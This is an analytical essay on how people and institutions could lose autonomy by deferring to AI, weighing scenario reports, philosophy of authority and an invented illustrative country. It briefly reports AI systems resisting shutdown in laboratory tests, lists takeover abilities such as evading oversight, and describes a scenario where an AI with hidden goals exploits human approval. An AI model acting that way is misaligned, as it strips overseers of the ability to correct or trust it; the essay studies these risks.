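# Loss of human autonomy through deference to AI: how to judge a path on which AI never seizes control

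## What it means to lose autonomy by deferring to AI

Loss of human autonomy through deference to AI is a scenario in which people and institutions hand their decisions to AI systems because the systems seem to decide better, and continue until they can no longer control their own affairs. The AI systems never seize control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a wider, overlapping thesis that humans could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental adoption of AI. Some writers also expect the process to bring more surveillance, weaker civil liberties and new social classes.

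People already lose autonomy in small ways by deferring to software. A driver moves to a new town and uses a navigation app to get to work. For the first few weeks she checks the app against road signs and her own sense of direction. It is nearly always right, so she stops checking. A year later her phone dies on the way home, and she cannot find a route she has driven two hundred times.

A driver who follows a navigation app home for a year loses little, since she gets home a little faster and could learn the way in a week of wrong turns. But suppose a town's housing office buys software that reads applications for rent support and recommends a yes or a no. In the first months, a caseworker reads each file and decides before looking at the recommendation. The two almost always match, so she starts looking at the recommendation first, and later reads only the files that seem odd. Her manager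 notices that she clears twice as many cases and raises her quota, which leaves no time to read files even if she wants to. New colleagues arrive who have never assessed an application by hand. Three years later, the council votes to give more weight to disability, but nobody there can explain how the software weighs it now or run the office for a month without the software.

The driver who gets lost when her app fails chose to use it, but the applicants had no say. A caseworker deferred to the AI on their behalf, and then the quota made it hard for her to stop. The dispute over this scenario is largely about whether deference across many such offices could become impossible for a whole society to undo.

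### The basic terms

*Deference* means adopting an AI's judgment or instruction in place of one's own, with little or no independent checking. The driver only consulted her app in her first weeks, but after that she deferred to it.

*Reliance*, the share of a person's or institution's decisions that currently follow AI advice, is easier to measure. If 95 of the housing office's 100 decisions this week match the software's recommendations, its reliance is 95 percent, whether the caseworkers read every file or none. High reliance is therefore weak evidence of deference. To tell the two apart, one has to see what people do when the advice is wrong.

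*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a driver might steer around a barrier onto a closed road because an app still shows the road as open. Deferring to a good app can be sensible, but automation bias is by definition a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms that researchers found in aviation and monitoring tasks long before chatbots: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on bad advice that it gives.

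Philosophers have several competing accounts of *autonomy*. For this scenario it means the ability to form one's own judgments, act on them, and change the arrangements one lives under. Bengio and colleagues start from self-rule, which they divide into authenticity (having values and motives that are really one's own) and agency (having the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices). Competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. Their account fits a person quite well but a town less well, which is why the definition here includes the ability to change arrangements. The town can lose control of how it distributes rent support even if every caseworker in the housing office thinks and acts freely at home.

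*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. *AI takeover* means AI systems gaining control against human wishes, by force, deception or coordinated action. Safety researchers work on alignment partly because a badly aligned system might attempt a takeover, but people can also lose autonomy by deferring to well-aligned systems. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin that humans could lose control of the future even if AIs faithfully followed the goals of the people operating them. The housing software may do exactly what the council bought it to do, and the council could still come to defer to it. If anything, good alignment makes the habit of deferring form faster, because checking feels pointless when it rarely turns up an error.

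### How this path differs from takeover, power grabs and job loss

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by cause: deliberate misuse by people, AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and unintended harm that emerges from the way AI fits into society. They place "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, in the last, systemic group and list it separately from power concentration and mass unemployment. They warn that real cases will mix the causes. The distinction is still useful because the evidence and remedies differ by cause.

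In an AI takeover, humans face an AI that acts against them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer for general readers, describes one version in which an AI helps build far more powerful versions of itself before humans can understand it. If its goals diverge from theirs, it could limit their chances of containing it. According to the expert assessment summarised by Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, the abilities that would matter are evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown. Researchers can look for these abilities, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes laboratory cases in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

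The town can become dependent on the housing software even if the software has none of these abilities. Anyone with the administrator's password could turn it off on Monday morning, but nobody does because the queue would reach the street by Tuesday. A laboratory test for deception or power-seeking could find nothing wrong with the software and miss this dependence.

When people use AI to seize power, somebody is seeking that power. The United Nations panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture" and undermine democratic accountability. It cites estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. People can lose autonomy through deference without anyone plotting to take control. Some people profit from that deference, including the software's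 vendor, but a town can lose the ability to run itself even if the vendor has no wish to run it. Deference can also make a power grab easier, because a public that follows an assistant's advice unchecked is a tempting target for whoever can adjust the advice. Once somebody does so to gain control, the case is a power grab and calls for investigators and prosecutors as well as better office habits.

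People could lose their autonomy by deferring to AI even if everyone stayed employed. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an April 2026 study of more than 20 companies by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the AI applications the group examined, workers supervised automated systems more and spent less time operating processes by hand. Whether such workers keep their judgment depends on what their supervision involves, and counting jobs doesn't measure that. Conversely, a translator who loses her clients to AI has lost income, but she can still think for herself and vote. The worry that links job loss to loss of autonomy is that governments and companies may give less attention to people whose work they no longer need.

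### The chain of five links

Stated as a sequence, the full scenario needs five things to happen.

1. People follow AI advice without checking it, including in cases where a check would have caught an error.
2. Reliance grows, and the abilities people would need to check the advice or do without it fade from disuse, a loss that researchers call deskilling.
3. Institutions hand over decisions, either through a deliberate transfer of authority (a handoff) or by letting the human signature become a formality.
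4. Surveillance expands, legal rights weaken, and society divides into those who control or can question the systems and those who live with the results.
5. People who want to take the decisions back find that they cannot.

Told as a story, this scenario may sound more likely than it is, because each step seems to follow naturally from the one before. Suppose each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of happening, given that all the earlier ones had happened. The chance of all five happening would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The 80 percent is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real figures. Strong evidence that people over-trust chatbots supports only the beginning of the scenario, and the later steps need evidence of their own.

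It also means that interrupting the process at any point stops the full scenario. The housing office could make its caseworkers decide one file in ten without the software, which might be enough to preserve their skill. A court could give applicants a right to a decision by an official who has read the file. Or the council might cancel the contract, accept a very bad year, and rebuild.

If the sequence stops partway, the harm already done remains. An applicant whom the software wrongly refuses in the first month, and whose file nobody reads, may lose her flat even if none of the later steps happen. Surveillance and social division have the most debatable place in the sequence, since a town could lose the ability to take its decisions back without installing any cameras. If that step didn't happen but the others did, the result would fall short of the full scenario but might still be permanent.

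### An old worry

E. M. Forster's 1909 short story "The Machine Stops" is an early and remarkably complete picture of people losing their autonomy to a machine. His characters live underground, each alone in a small room, and a single Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. They serve it, Forster wrote, with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". Each person knows her own task, and nobody understands the whole. When the Machine starts to fail, they complain to a committee, then get used to the stinking bath water and mouldy fruit. When it stops, they die. Forster feared that people would lose their skills and eventually be unable to live any other way. The Machine never plots against its users, who come to worship it without being made to.

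Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), disputed the common belief that humans could always understand and correct the machines they built. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960, he argued that a machine might be open to criticism in principle but act so fast that the criticism came too late to be useful. He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Alignment researchers often quote the part about purpose, but the part about interruption matters more for the deference path because it applies to institutions that hand over decisions and then cannot take them back.

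In the mid-1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, and he watched people defer to it. His secretary, who had seen him working on it for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that some decisions call for human judgment and that people ought not to give them to computers, even if computers could make them. This objection is to the handover itself, so it applies however accurate the computer is. He also argued that an organisation can build a computer so deeply into its workings that it cannot remove the computer without wrecking itself, and then mistake this dependence for proof that it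 needed the computer all along.

His book still had admirers when Siri and Alexa were the familiar examples of AI. Ramon Lopez de Mantaras, who directed Spain's national AI research institute, recommended it in Pew Research Center's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, a canvassing of experts about life in 2030. The experts' most common concerns included less control over one's own life, surveillance, wider social divides as jobs disappear, and skills lost through dependence. These concerns cover most of the chain, but they were listed separately. The comedian and technologist Baratunde Thurston expected people to follow a metaphorical "GPS line" through the day. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, warned that without proper watchdogs over industry people would end up "functionally rich and decisionally poor", a description that also fits the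 driver.

### Where the subject stands in late 2026

The idea of gradual disempowerment reached a mass audience on 19 October 2026 in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). According to the article's summary, researchers want preparation for it to begin now, and one of them calls it "a civilization-scale problem". CBS News could assume in its headline that readers had not heard of this slower scenario, whereas takeover was familiar enough by then for Axios to explain "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for their guess at the odds of an AI catastrophe. A day later, EconoTimes pointed out that the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues describes a scenario without giving a probability or timetable.

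AI companies have begun to study loss of autonomy in individuals. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models to find out how often the AI undermined users' judgment about beliefs, values or actions.

The most careful official treatment is probably the autonomy section that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They class risks to autonomy as systemic risks, alongside effects on the labour market, and loss of control as a malfunction. Much of the section covers companion chatbots and mental health, which bear only indirectly on deference. They cite some data on the early links, including experiments on automation bias and a clinical study of skill loss, and call for more.

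They are far more cautious about extending these claims from individuals to institutions. They note an argument that people with weaker decision-making skills would oversee AI less well in critical sectors, which could make institutions less accountable over time. Damage to individual autonomy might also accumulate across economic, political and social systems until it crossed some threshold. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and add that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects. In July the United Nations panel similarly concluded that the pathway from individual use of AI to outcomes for society "remains poorly understood", because the existing evidence consists of snapshots and does not follow the effects as they build up.

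## Stating the scenario precisely enough to test

Most versions of the scenario in which people lose their autonomy by deferring to AI are hard to refute. For example, the claim that people will rely on AI more and more until they can no longer run their own affairs has no date, so a decade in which this doesn't happen doesn't count against it. Rising use of AI seems to confirm the claim, but use would also rise if everybody checked the advice carefully. If the public revolts, a defender can answer that the decline is slow and the revolt will pass.

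Even careful readers can disagree about what happens in a vague scenario. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by an alignment researcher, was an early picture of humans losing control without a sudden catastrophe. The news site Vox read its first half as describing "human irrelevance" rather than extinction. In the comments, Carl Shulman complained that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking no robot armies would seize control. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state. He did expect a robot takeover, perhaps about a year after things went badly wrong, but had focused on the last period when people could still have done something. A reader who imagines a decline over generations will look for very different evidence from one who imagines a robot takeover after about a year.

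Sorting scenarios into types doesn't necessarily make them testable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper that describes each risk along set dimensions, labels gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents. It labels competency, entity and order "variable", which rules nothing out. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin wanted to move beyond narratives to mechanisms, actors and incentives. He rated scenarios of social "decay" as highly plausible but mostly not very severe, because he could not identify a failure mode that led from many moderate harms to a permanent catastrophe. He described his scores as first intuitions, but the lack of an identified failure mode is a real gap in these scenarios.

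Anyone who wants a testable version has to fill in at least these details:

- Who defers. Caseworkers, ministers and voters may behave differently, and a study of one group is weak evidence about the others.
- On what. A person might follow an AI's choice of route without a thought and still refuse its advice on how to vote.
- Why. Someone who trusts an AI and someone who fears falling behind a rival will react to different events.
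- Over how many years. Without a deadline, no forecast can fail.
- What would slow the process. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He would add political movements, countries that adopt AI at different speeds, and people who resist because they feel pushed.
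- What would count as irreversible.

Irreversibility is the hardest of these to define. Christiano described one version in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. In it, people build a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no other options, and the system could stop them if they tried to undo it. Eventually they can't reverse the changes, because almost everyone acting in the world is an AI that doesn't want them to. The deference path requires only that people have no other options, since the AIs don't need to resist.

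Shulman raised a problem for any such halfway state. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to reverse the damage, while people who could no longer reverse it would go on to lose nearly everything. Anyone who defends the deference path therefore has to explain why people with good AI don't ask it to help them regain control.

One workable threshold is crossed when an elected government with a majority, the legal authority and enough money tries to take a class of decisions back from AI, but officials still can't make those decisions without it at the end of the government's term. The threshold is imperfect, since a later government might succeed after ten years of rebuilding. But unlike "humanity loses control", it describes something an observer could check.

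### Why societies might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that today's economies, cultures and states mostly give people things they want, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that none of these systems can run without human labour, thought and cooperation. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content, whatever its leaders would prefer. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

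If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens. The deliberate controls weaken too, because a strike achieves little at a company that doesn't need the strikers. Societies already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may be better than humans at pursuing those rewards.

In the economy, most people can steer what companies produce because they earn wages and spend them. Consumer spending is around 70 percent of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If companies replaced workers with AI, people would lose the wages that give them this influence. Kulveit and colleagues list several pressures on companies to do so. A company can copy an AI in moments but needs years to train a person, and it has to pay taxes and a minimum wage only when it employs a person. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over,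 which gives employers another reason to automate.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable but steer less and less of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to afford food, land or energy. In a simplified model the paper uses as an illustration, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a decade of rising wages would not refute its argument. The paper proposes more direct measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount those systems spend without supervision. It doesn't give a threshold for either figure, and it lists the tipping points among the questions still to research.

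Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about culture on the fact that ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting any human. People might not notice a decline. The paper gives the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

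States depend on people to pay taxes, provide security and run the legal system. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, so a ruler who replaces them with machines removes a check on the state. AI could also help the ruler detect a protest before it grows. Courts and legislatures that let AI draft and interpret the law might produce rules that citizens can't follow without an AI of their own.

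The closest comparison is with *rentier states*, countries whose governments live largely on income from resources such as oil. A government with enough oil money has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and it can spend that money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. Its citizens, who pay little tax, take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where governments live on taxes from AI profits. One could test this by checking whether governments spend less on schools, or respond less to voters, as the share of revenue from taxes on wages falls. Norway fits this pattern poorly, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But every oil state has still needed human police and officials. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a state that needed neither would be under even less pressure to respond to its citizens.

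One part of society might be able to repair another, but the repair can also weaken people's influence. Suppose a country taxes its AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them, which gives the state leverage over them. Or suppose the country gives officials the power to protect the public from manipulative AI content. Those officials can then decide what people see. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state would speed each other up. However, they also say the connections between these domains are neutral towards human values, so improvements could spread through them as well as losses. People who lose their jobs can still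 vote, for example, but we need evidence beyond this argument to tell whether they would use their votes in time.

Little of this requires anyone to defer to an AI. A factory owner who replaces her workers with machines isn't deferring to the machines' judgment. Deference matters mainly in the part about the state, where politicians keep their formal powers but increasingly ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the law is. Evidence that people over-trust chatbots would therefore hardly affect the economic part of the argument, and falling wages would be weak evidence that people defer.

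### Trust and competition

Two insurers that have stopped checking their AI's decisions on claims would look the same from outside, even if they had stopped for different reasons. At one, the managers might have watched the AI outperform their staff for two years and think checking is a waste of time. At the other, the managers might suspect that the AI makes bad mistakes but skip the checks because a rival pays claims in ten minutes and they would lose customers if they took a day.

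Kulveit and colleagues mix these motives when they write that companies will face more pressure to adopt AI as it proves effective. They put most weight on competition, arguing that a company that keeps strict human oversight might become unable to compete. In Martin's scenario "Misaligned Metrics", competition is nearly the only motive. Companies rush out AI systems that are profitable but unreliable, officials misuse them, and key decision-makers grow feebler, although people have little reason to trust the systems.

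Researchers could separate the motives by watching what happens after a well-publicised error. The insurer that trusts the AI should start checking again, at least for a while, but the one worried about its rival already expected errors and will keep delegating as long as the rival does. Researchers could also compare organisations that face strong competition with ones that face none, such as a town's only licensing office. If trust is the main reason they delegate, both should check about equally little when they use the same software. This comparison needs care, because a tight budget can put as much pressure on a public office as a rival puts on a company. A rule that made every insurer review claims at the same time would be more informative. Managers who had delegated out of fear would probably welcome the rule and do the reviews properly, while those who trust the AI would probably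 treat the reviews as paperwork.

Evidence in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, gives some reason to doubt that trust alone would lead people to defer to AI very much. The report cites a study in which 90 percent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when the AI's advice was rated higher in quality. Researchers call this reluctance *algorithm aversion*. But preferences in a study may be a poor guide to how an employee with a heavy workload and little time would use AI.

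The same publication describes how the UK's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new finance interfaces increasingly let AI take actions such as trading or transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. Delegation in finance seems to be growing, but a count of interfaces cannot show whether the people responsible are delegating because they trust the AI or because they fear their competitors.

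People may also follow an AI because they have no workable alternative. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes desk workers in 2028 who rely on a few companies' tools for this reason. Trust or competition may have started their reliance, but by then neither is needed to sustain it.

### Which published scenarios contain deference

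The clearest example of deference is "Transformation Economy", one of the Government Office for Science's five futures for 2030. AI systems mostly act as intended. People keep final approval of high-level strategic decisions, but they override AI less and less and gradually lose influence over decisions. In "Take-Off", another of the five, people almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. But the leading AI has hidden goals and uses its freedom to pursue them, so deference contributes to an AI takeover.

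"Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" are useful to compare because AI has the same capability score in both and errs so rarely that people trust it. In "Augmented Growth", law, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, but many workers still lose skills and struggle when the systems fail. In "Transformation Economy", newer AI-based firms disrupt slower ones, and other businesses accept legal risks to keep up. In these scenarios, trust alone evidently doesn't decide whether people stay in charge. In the two futures where AI progress slows, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", workers manage teams of AI agents but check on them periodically.

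These futures show much less of what deference is supposed to cause. In "Transformation Economy", society splits into a small group of asset owners and a majority in insecure work, but the cause is job loss. None of the five shows deference weakening civil liberties or covers whether anyone could reverse the arrangement. The scenarios have no likelihoods attached, and by design they exclude anything the British government might do in response, so the absence of state resistance is not a prediction.

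Özcan and colleagues show how a society could become stuck without much deference. In an ending called "Silicon Blackmail", three American companies supply AI that European businesses can't do without. When the European Union tries to tighten data protection, the companies warn that they might leave, and the EU backs down. American states that want to audit hiring software face the same threat. By 2029, elections still happen and civil liberties are largely intact, but governments avoid passing laws that the companies might punish them for. Officials know what they want and have no illusions about the companies, but they have no way to do without them. Researchers could look for evidence of this dependence in contracts and switching costs, but a psychology experiment on over-trust would not detect it.

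The "Diplomacy" scenario shows deference on a small scale, with many programmers accepting most of an AI's suggestions and reviewing the code carefully only when something breaks. In "A Bright Winter", where AI progress stalls, doctors learn to cross-check AI recommendations.

Christiano's 2019 scenario is harder to classify. In its first half, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and what they can measure drifts away from what they want. The results still look fine to the people who rate them, but the problem lies in facts too complicated for humans to grasp. People accept AI's work without being able to check it, which is a kind of deference. But Christiano was describing what happens if researchers fail to make AI share its users' intentions, and the deference path can go wrong even if they succeed.

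Boaz Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) shows that a well-informed writer can leave deference out of a list of ways AI might go badly. Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, considers catastrophic misuse, misaligned AI, concentration of power, a global shift towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" of many smaller failures. He also discusses a permanent underclass, but one caused by AI making human labour worthless. He doubts it could last in a working democracy, because suffering voters would force the government to act. He treats mass surveillance as something people in power might use AI for. He worries, for example, about a government whose AI tax agents would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after its opponents.

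That conflicts with the deference path, on which voters might lose the ability to judge what the government should do. Barak comes closest to the subject when he says he distrusts remedies that cede more control to a "good" AI. Yet he also wants AI to monitor governments and other AIs. If the people overseeing those monitors stopped checking their reports, they would be deferring to AI at the level of oversight.

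### An illustration: one democracy from 2027 to 2036

The following country and its numbers are invented. The story illustrates how the pieces could fit together and is not a forecast.

The country has twelve million people, independent courts and a free press. In 2027 its social ministry gives 6,000 caseworkers an AI adviser for disability and housing claims. In the first year they reject 11 percent of its recommendations, and auditors find that the AI was usually right. Caseworkers hear about this, and by the end of 2028 they reject 1 percent. When auditors slip deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue, caseworkers approve four out of five of them.

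In 2029 the ministry's training college drops its course on assessing a claim from scratch, because new recruits never have to do it. Many of the people who could have taught it retire. In 2030 a software fault stops the AI for three days, and most offices close until it comes back.

So far, people have deferred to the AI because they trust it. Then a neighbouring country starts issuing business licences within an hour, and several large employers move there. Parliament passes a law under which AI decisions on licences, tax audits and benefits take effect unless an official objects within 24 hours. Some ministers admit they would prefer more checking but say the country must act quickly. Their staff now ask the AI what existing law allows before drafting new laws.

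The AI makes fewer mistakes when it has more data, so in 2031 Parliament lets agencies link bank, health and electricity records. Parliament also limits appeals to errors in those records. An applicant can show that the AI got her income wrong, but she can't challenge how it weighed her illness. Almost all appeals come from companies and wealthy families, who win most of them by hiring specialists who know which records to correct.

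In 2032 journalists discover that the AI has refused support to 30,000 people whose illnesses come and go. It was following an instruction that officials wrote in 2027 and later forgot. Large protests follow, and a new government wins the election on a promise to bring back human decisions. It has a solid majority and plenty of money. It hires 4,000 assessors but can find only a few dozen people to train them, and claims soon take eleven months. The government asks the AI to plan a smoother transition, and gets a plan that nobody in the ministry can judge. After a second winter of late payments, it brings the AI back and calls the move temporary. At the next election, in 2036, the AI still decides nearly every claim, licence and audit, and no party promises to change that.

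| Years | Link | What an observer would see if the step failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 1. People follow AI unchecked | Caseworkers accept nearly all the sound recommendations but catch most of the planted errors |
| 2029–30 | 2. Reliance grows and skills fade | During the three-day fault, offices decide claims by hand, slowly but about as accurately as in 2026 |
| 2030 | 3. Institutions hand over decisions | Parliament votes the law down, a court strikes it out, or officials regularly use their 24 hours to overturn decisions |
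| 2031 | 4. Surveillance grows and rights weaken | Agencies keep their records separate, and applicants can still challenge the AI's reasoning |
| 2031 | 4. Society stratifies | Rich and poor applicants appeal about equally often and win about equally often |
| 2032–36 | 5. The arrangement cannot be reversed | Waiting times peak in 2033 and then fall, and by 2036 human assessors decide most claims without the AI |

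An observer could check the first two rows by 2030, using planted errors and a drill in which the ministry switches the AI off. The last row can't be checked until a government tries to take the decisions back. If the scandal of 2032 had never broken, the country might have gone on for decades without trying. An observer could not have told whether its people were unable to change the arrangement or had looked at the results and reasonably decided to keep it.

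## Telling warranted deference from a loss of autonomy

When auditors in the invented country found that the AI was usually right, a caseworker who responded by rejecting fewer of its recommendations was doing her job better. If all deference counted as lost autonomy, that improvement would count as harm, and so would a patient's decision to take a good doctor's advice.

Deference to an AI is *warranted* when the AI's record on the kind of question being asked justifies it and the person could withdraw it. This definition is hard to apply, partly because philosophers disagree about what a person might lose by deferring.

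### What could be lost

Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher, handed her savings to an AI adviser six years ago. She wants to pay for her grandchildren's education and refuses to profit from weapons. The AI has invested accordingly and earned higher returns than she ever did. She no longer reads the statements and couldn't understand them if she did. The company that runs the AI is allowed to change how it invests at any time without telling her, though it has never done so.

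If autonomy means authenticity, or acting on values that are really one's own, Ruth has lost none of it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, takes a similar view. It considers a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, when someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. Deference that has none of these effects on her beliefs, value judgments or actions isn't disempowering by this definition.

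If autonomy means competence, the ability to judge unaided, Ruth has lost a good deal of it. She wouldn't find out if the AI put a tenth of her money into an arms manufacturer, and she would go on believing that her savings reflected her principles. But competence is a demanding standard, since hardly anyone can check the design of a bridge or a vaccine. Sharma and colleagues sensibly limit it to the skills a person needs to see the world accurately, work out what she values, or act on those values, so they don't mind if people with GPS forget how to navigate by the stars. By that rule, Ruth should worry that she can no longer read a statement, but she can forget how to calculate a bond yield.

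The political philosopher Philip Pettit would ask what the company *could* do to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, he holds that people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Philosophers call this freedom *non-domination*. The standard example is a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. He suffers less than a cruel master's slave, but he still has a master, and learning to keep that master in a good mood doesn't make him freer. Pettit's remedy is to reduce the master's power rather than make him kinder. By this standard, Ruth is less free than she was six years ago, even though the company has never used its power.

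Power is arbitrary, in Pettit's sense, when the people it affects don't control it. He gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions and she can end the arrangement tomorrow. Ruth could put the company in Bob's position with a contract that binds it to her written instructions and lets her leave at a month's notice. That would largely answer Pettit's worry, but she still wouldn't be able to read a statement. Or she might own the software and study every page it produced, but gradually let it persuade her to drop her objection to weapons, an objection she would have kept if she had thought it over alone. She would then have kept her competence, and no company would have power over her, but she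 would have lost authenticity.

Non-domination also has weaknesses. Some critics think it is only an obscure name for being reliably left alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community in which publicly known, non-arbitrary rules regulate every detail of life. Nobody there is anyone's master, but most people wouldn't want to live in it, and a town that AI ran by published rules might be similar. Pettit's definition concerns power held by people or groups, so it is unclear whether Ruth would have a master if nobody controlled her adviser.

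Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns Pettit's idea into a quantity. A person's power, in his model, is the best result she can guarantee by her own choices whatever the adviser tells her. The adviser's good behaviour therefore doesn't increase it. Let ε be the share of decisions in which she simply does as the adviser says. From one round of advice to the next, that share changes like this:

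ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly the advice builds the habit of following it, and δ measures how fast the habit fades. With the invented values η = 0.1 and δ = 0, and ε starting at 0, ε reaches 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, after ten rounds, although the person was free to ignore the advice every time. Oberman proves that a higher ε never increases what the person can guarantee and may reduce it, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who sees a suggested detour, guesses that there is traffic ahead, and picks a different road. It probably exaggerates the loss for such people.

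### Why following someone else can be right

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by working things out for themselves. Suppose a hiker wants to get home alive and her guide tells her to turn back. The guide has already considered the clouds, so his instruction should replace her own reasoning about them. If she weighed his instruction against her opinion of the clouds, she would count the same evidence twice and let her poorer reading of it influence her decision.

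*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out two further conditions in Raz's theory. The authority must base its instructions on reasons that apply to the person, so the guide must not turn back to keep a dinner date. The question must also be one where deciding well matters more than deciding for oneself. Raz thought a person who defers under these conditions keeps her "ultimate self-reliance", because she uses her own judgment to recognise the authority.

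Kirby points out that this works only if she has good grounds to believe that the authority meets the conditions. Raz wrote that people must be able to know an authority is legitimate, but he also defended governments that act on true beliefs about the good life. Kirby argues that this defence works only if authority can bind citizens who don't recognise it. Placani criticises the knowledge requirement itself in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. In practice, the requirement means Ruth would need evidence of her AI adviser's record that doesn't come from the adviser.

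Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends Raz's theory from action to belief. She argues that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes, that person's belief should replace my own reasons on the matter. She thinks such deference follows from governing oneself well and doesn't threaten autonomy. Baril notes, in a review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. That seems right for a thermometer. If it shows 39 degrees, a sensible person doesn't average the reading with her feeling that she is fine.

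However, replacing *all* one's own reasons may go too far. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that doing so leads to problematic results. One difficulty is that a person may know something her source can't detect, such as that she drank hot tea just before putting a thermometer in her mouth.

### When a doctor should overrule the AI

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents results for MAI-DxO, a system that gathers information about a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. The hardest part of the evaluation used 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The AI reached the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of them, while physicians reached it in 36 percent with textbooks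 and online references and 22 percent without. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and the physicians 47. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital could call in specialists, and a simulation can't show whether real patients would do better. Even so, the gap is large enough that a doctor who overrules the AI on such a case needs a good reason.

Suppose a doctor uses the system on 100 of the hardest cases and overrides it in 20. The figures for her overrides are invented. If the AI was right in 10 of those 20 cases and the doctor in 5, accuracy falls from 83 percent to 83 − 10 + 5 = 78 percent. If the AI was right in 4 and the doctor in 12, accuracy rises to 83 − 4 + 12 = 91 percent. She should override only if she does better than the AI on the cases she picks, whatever her average score across all cases.

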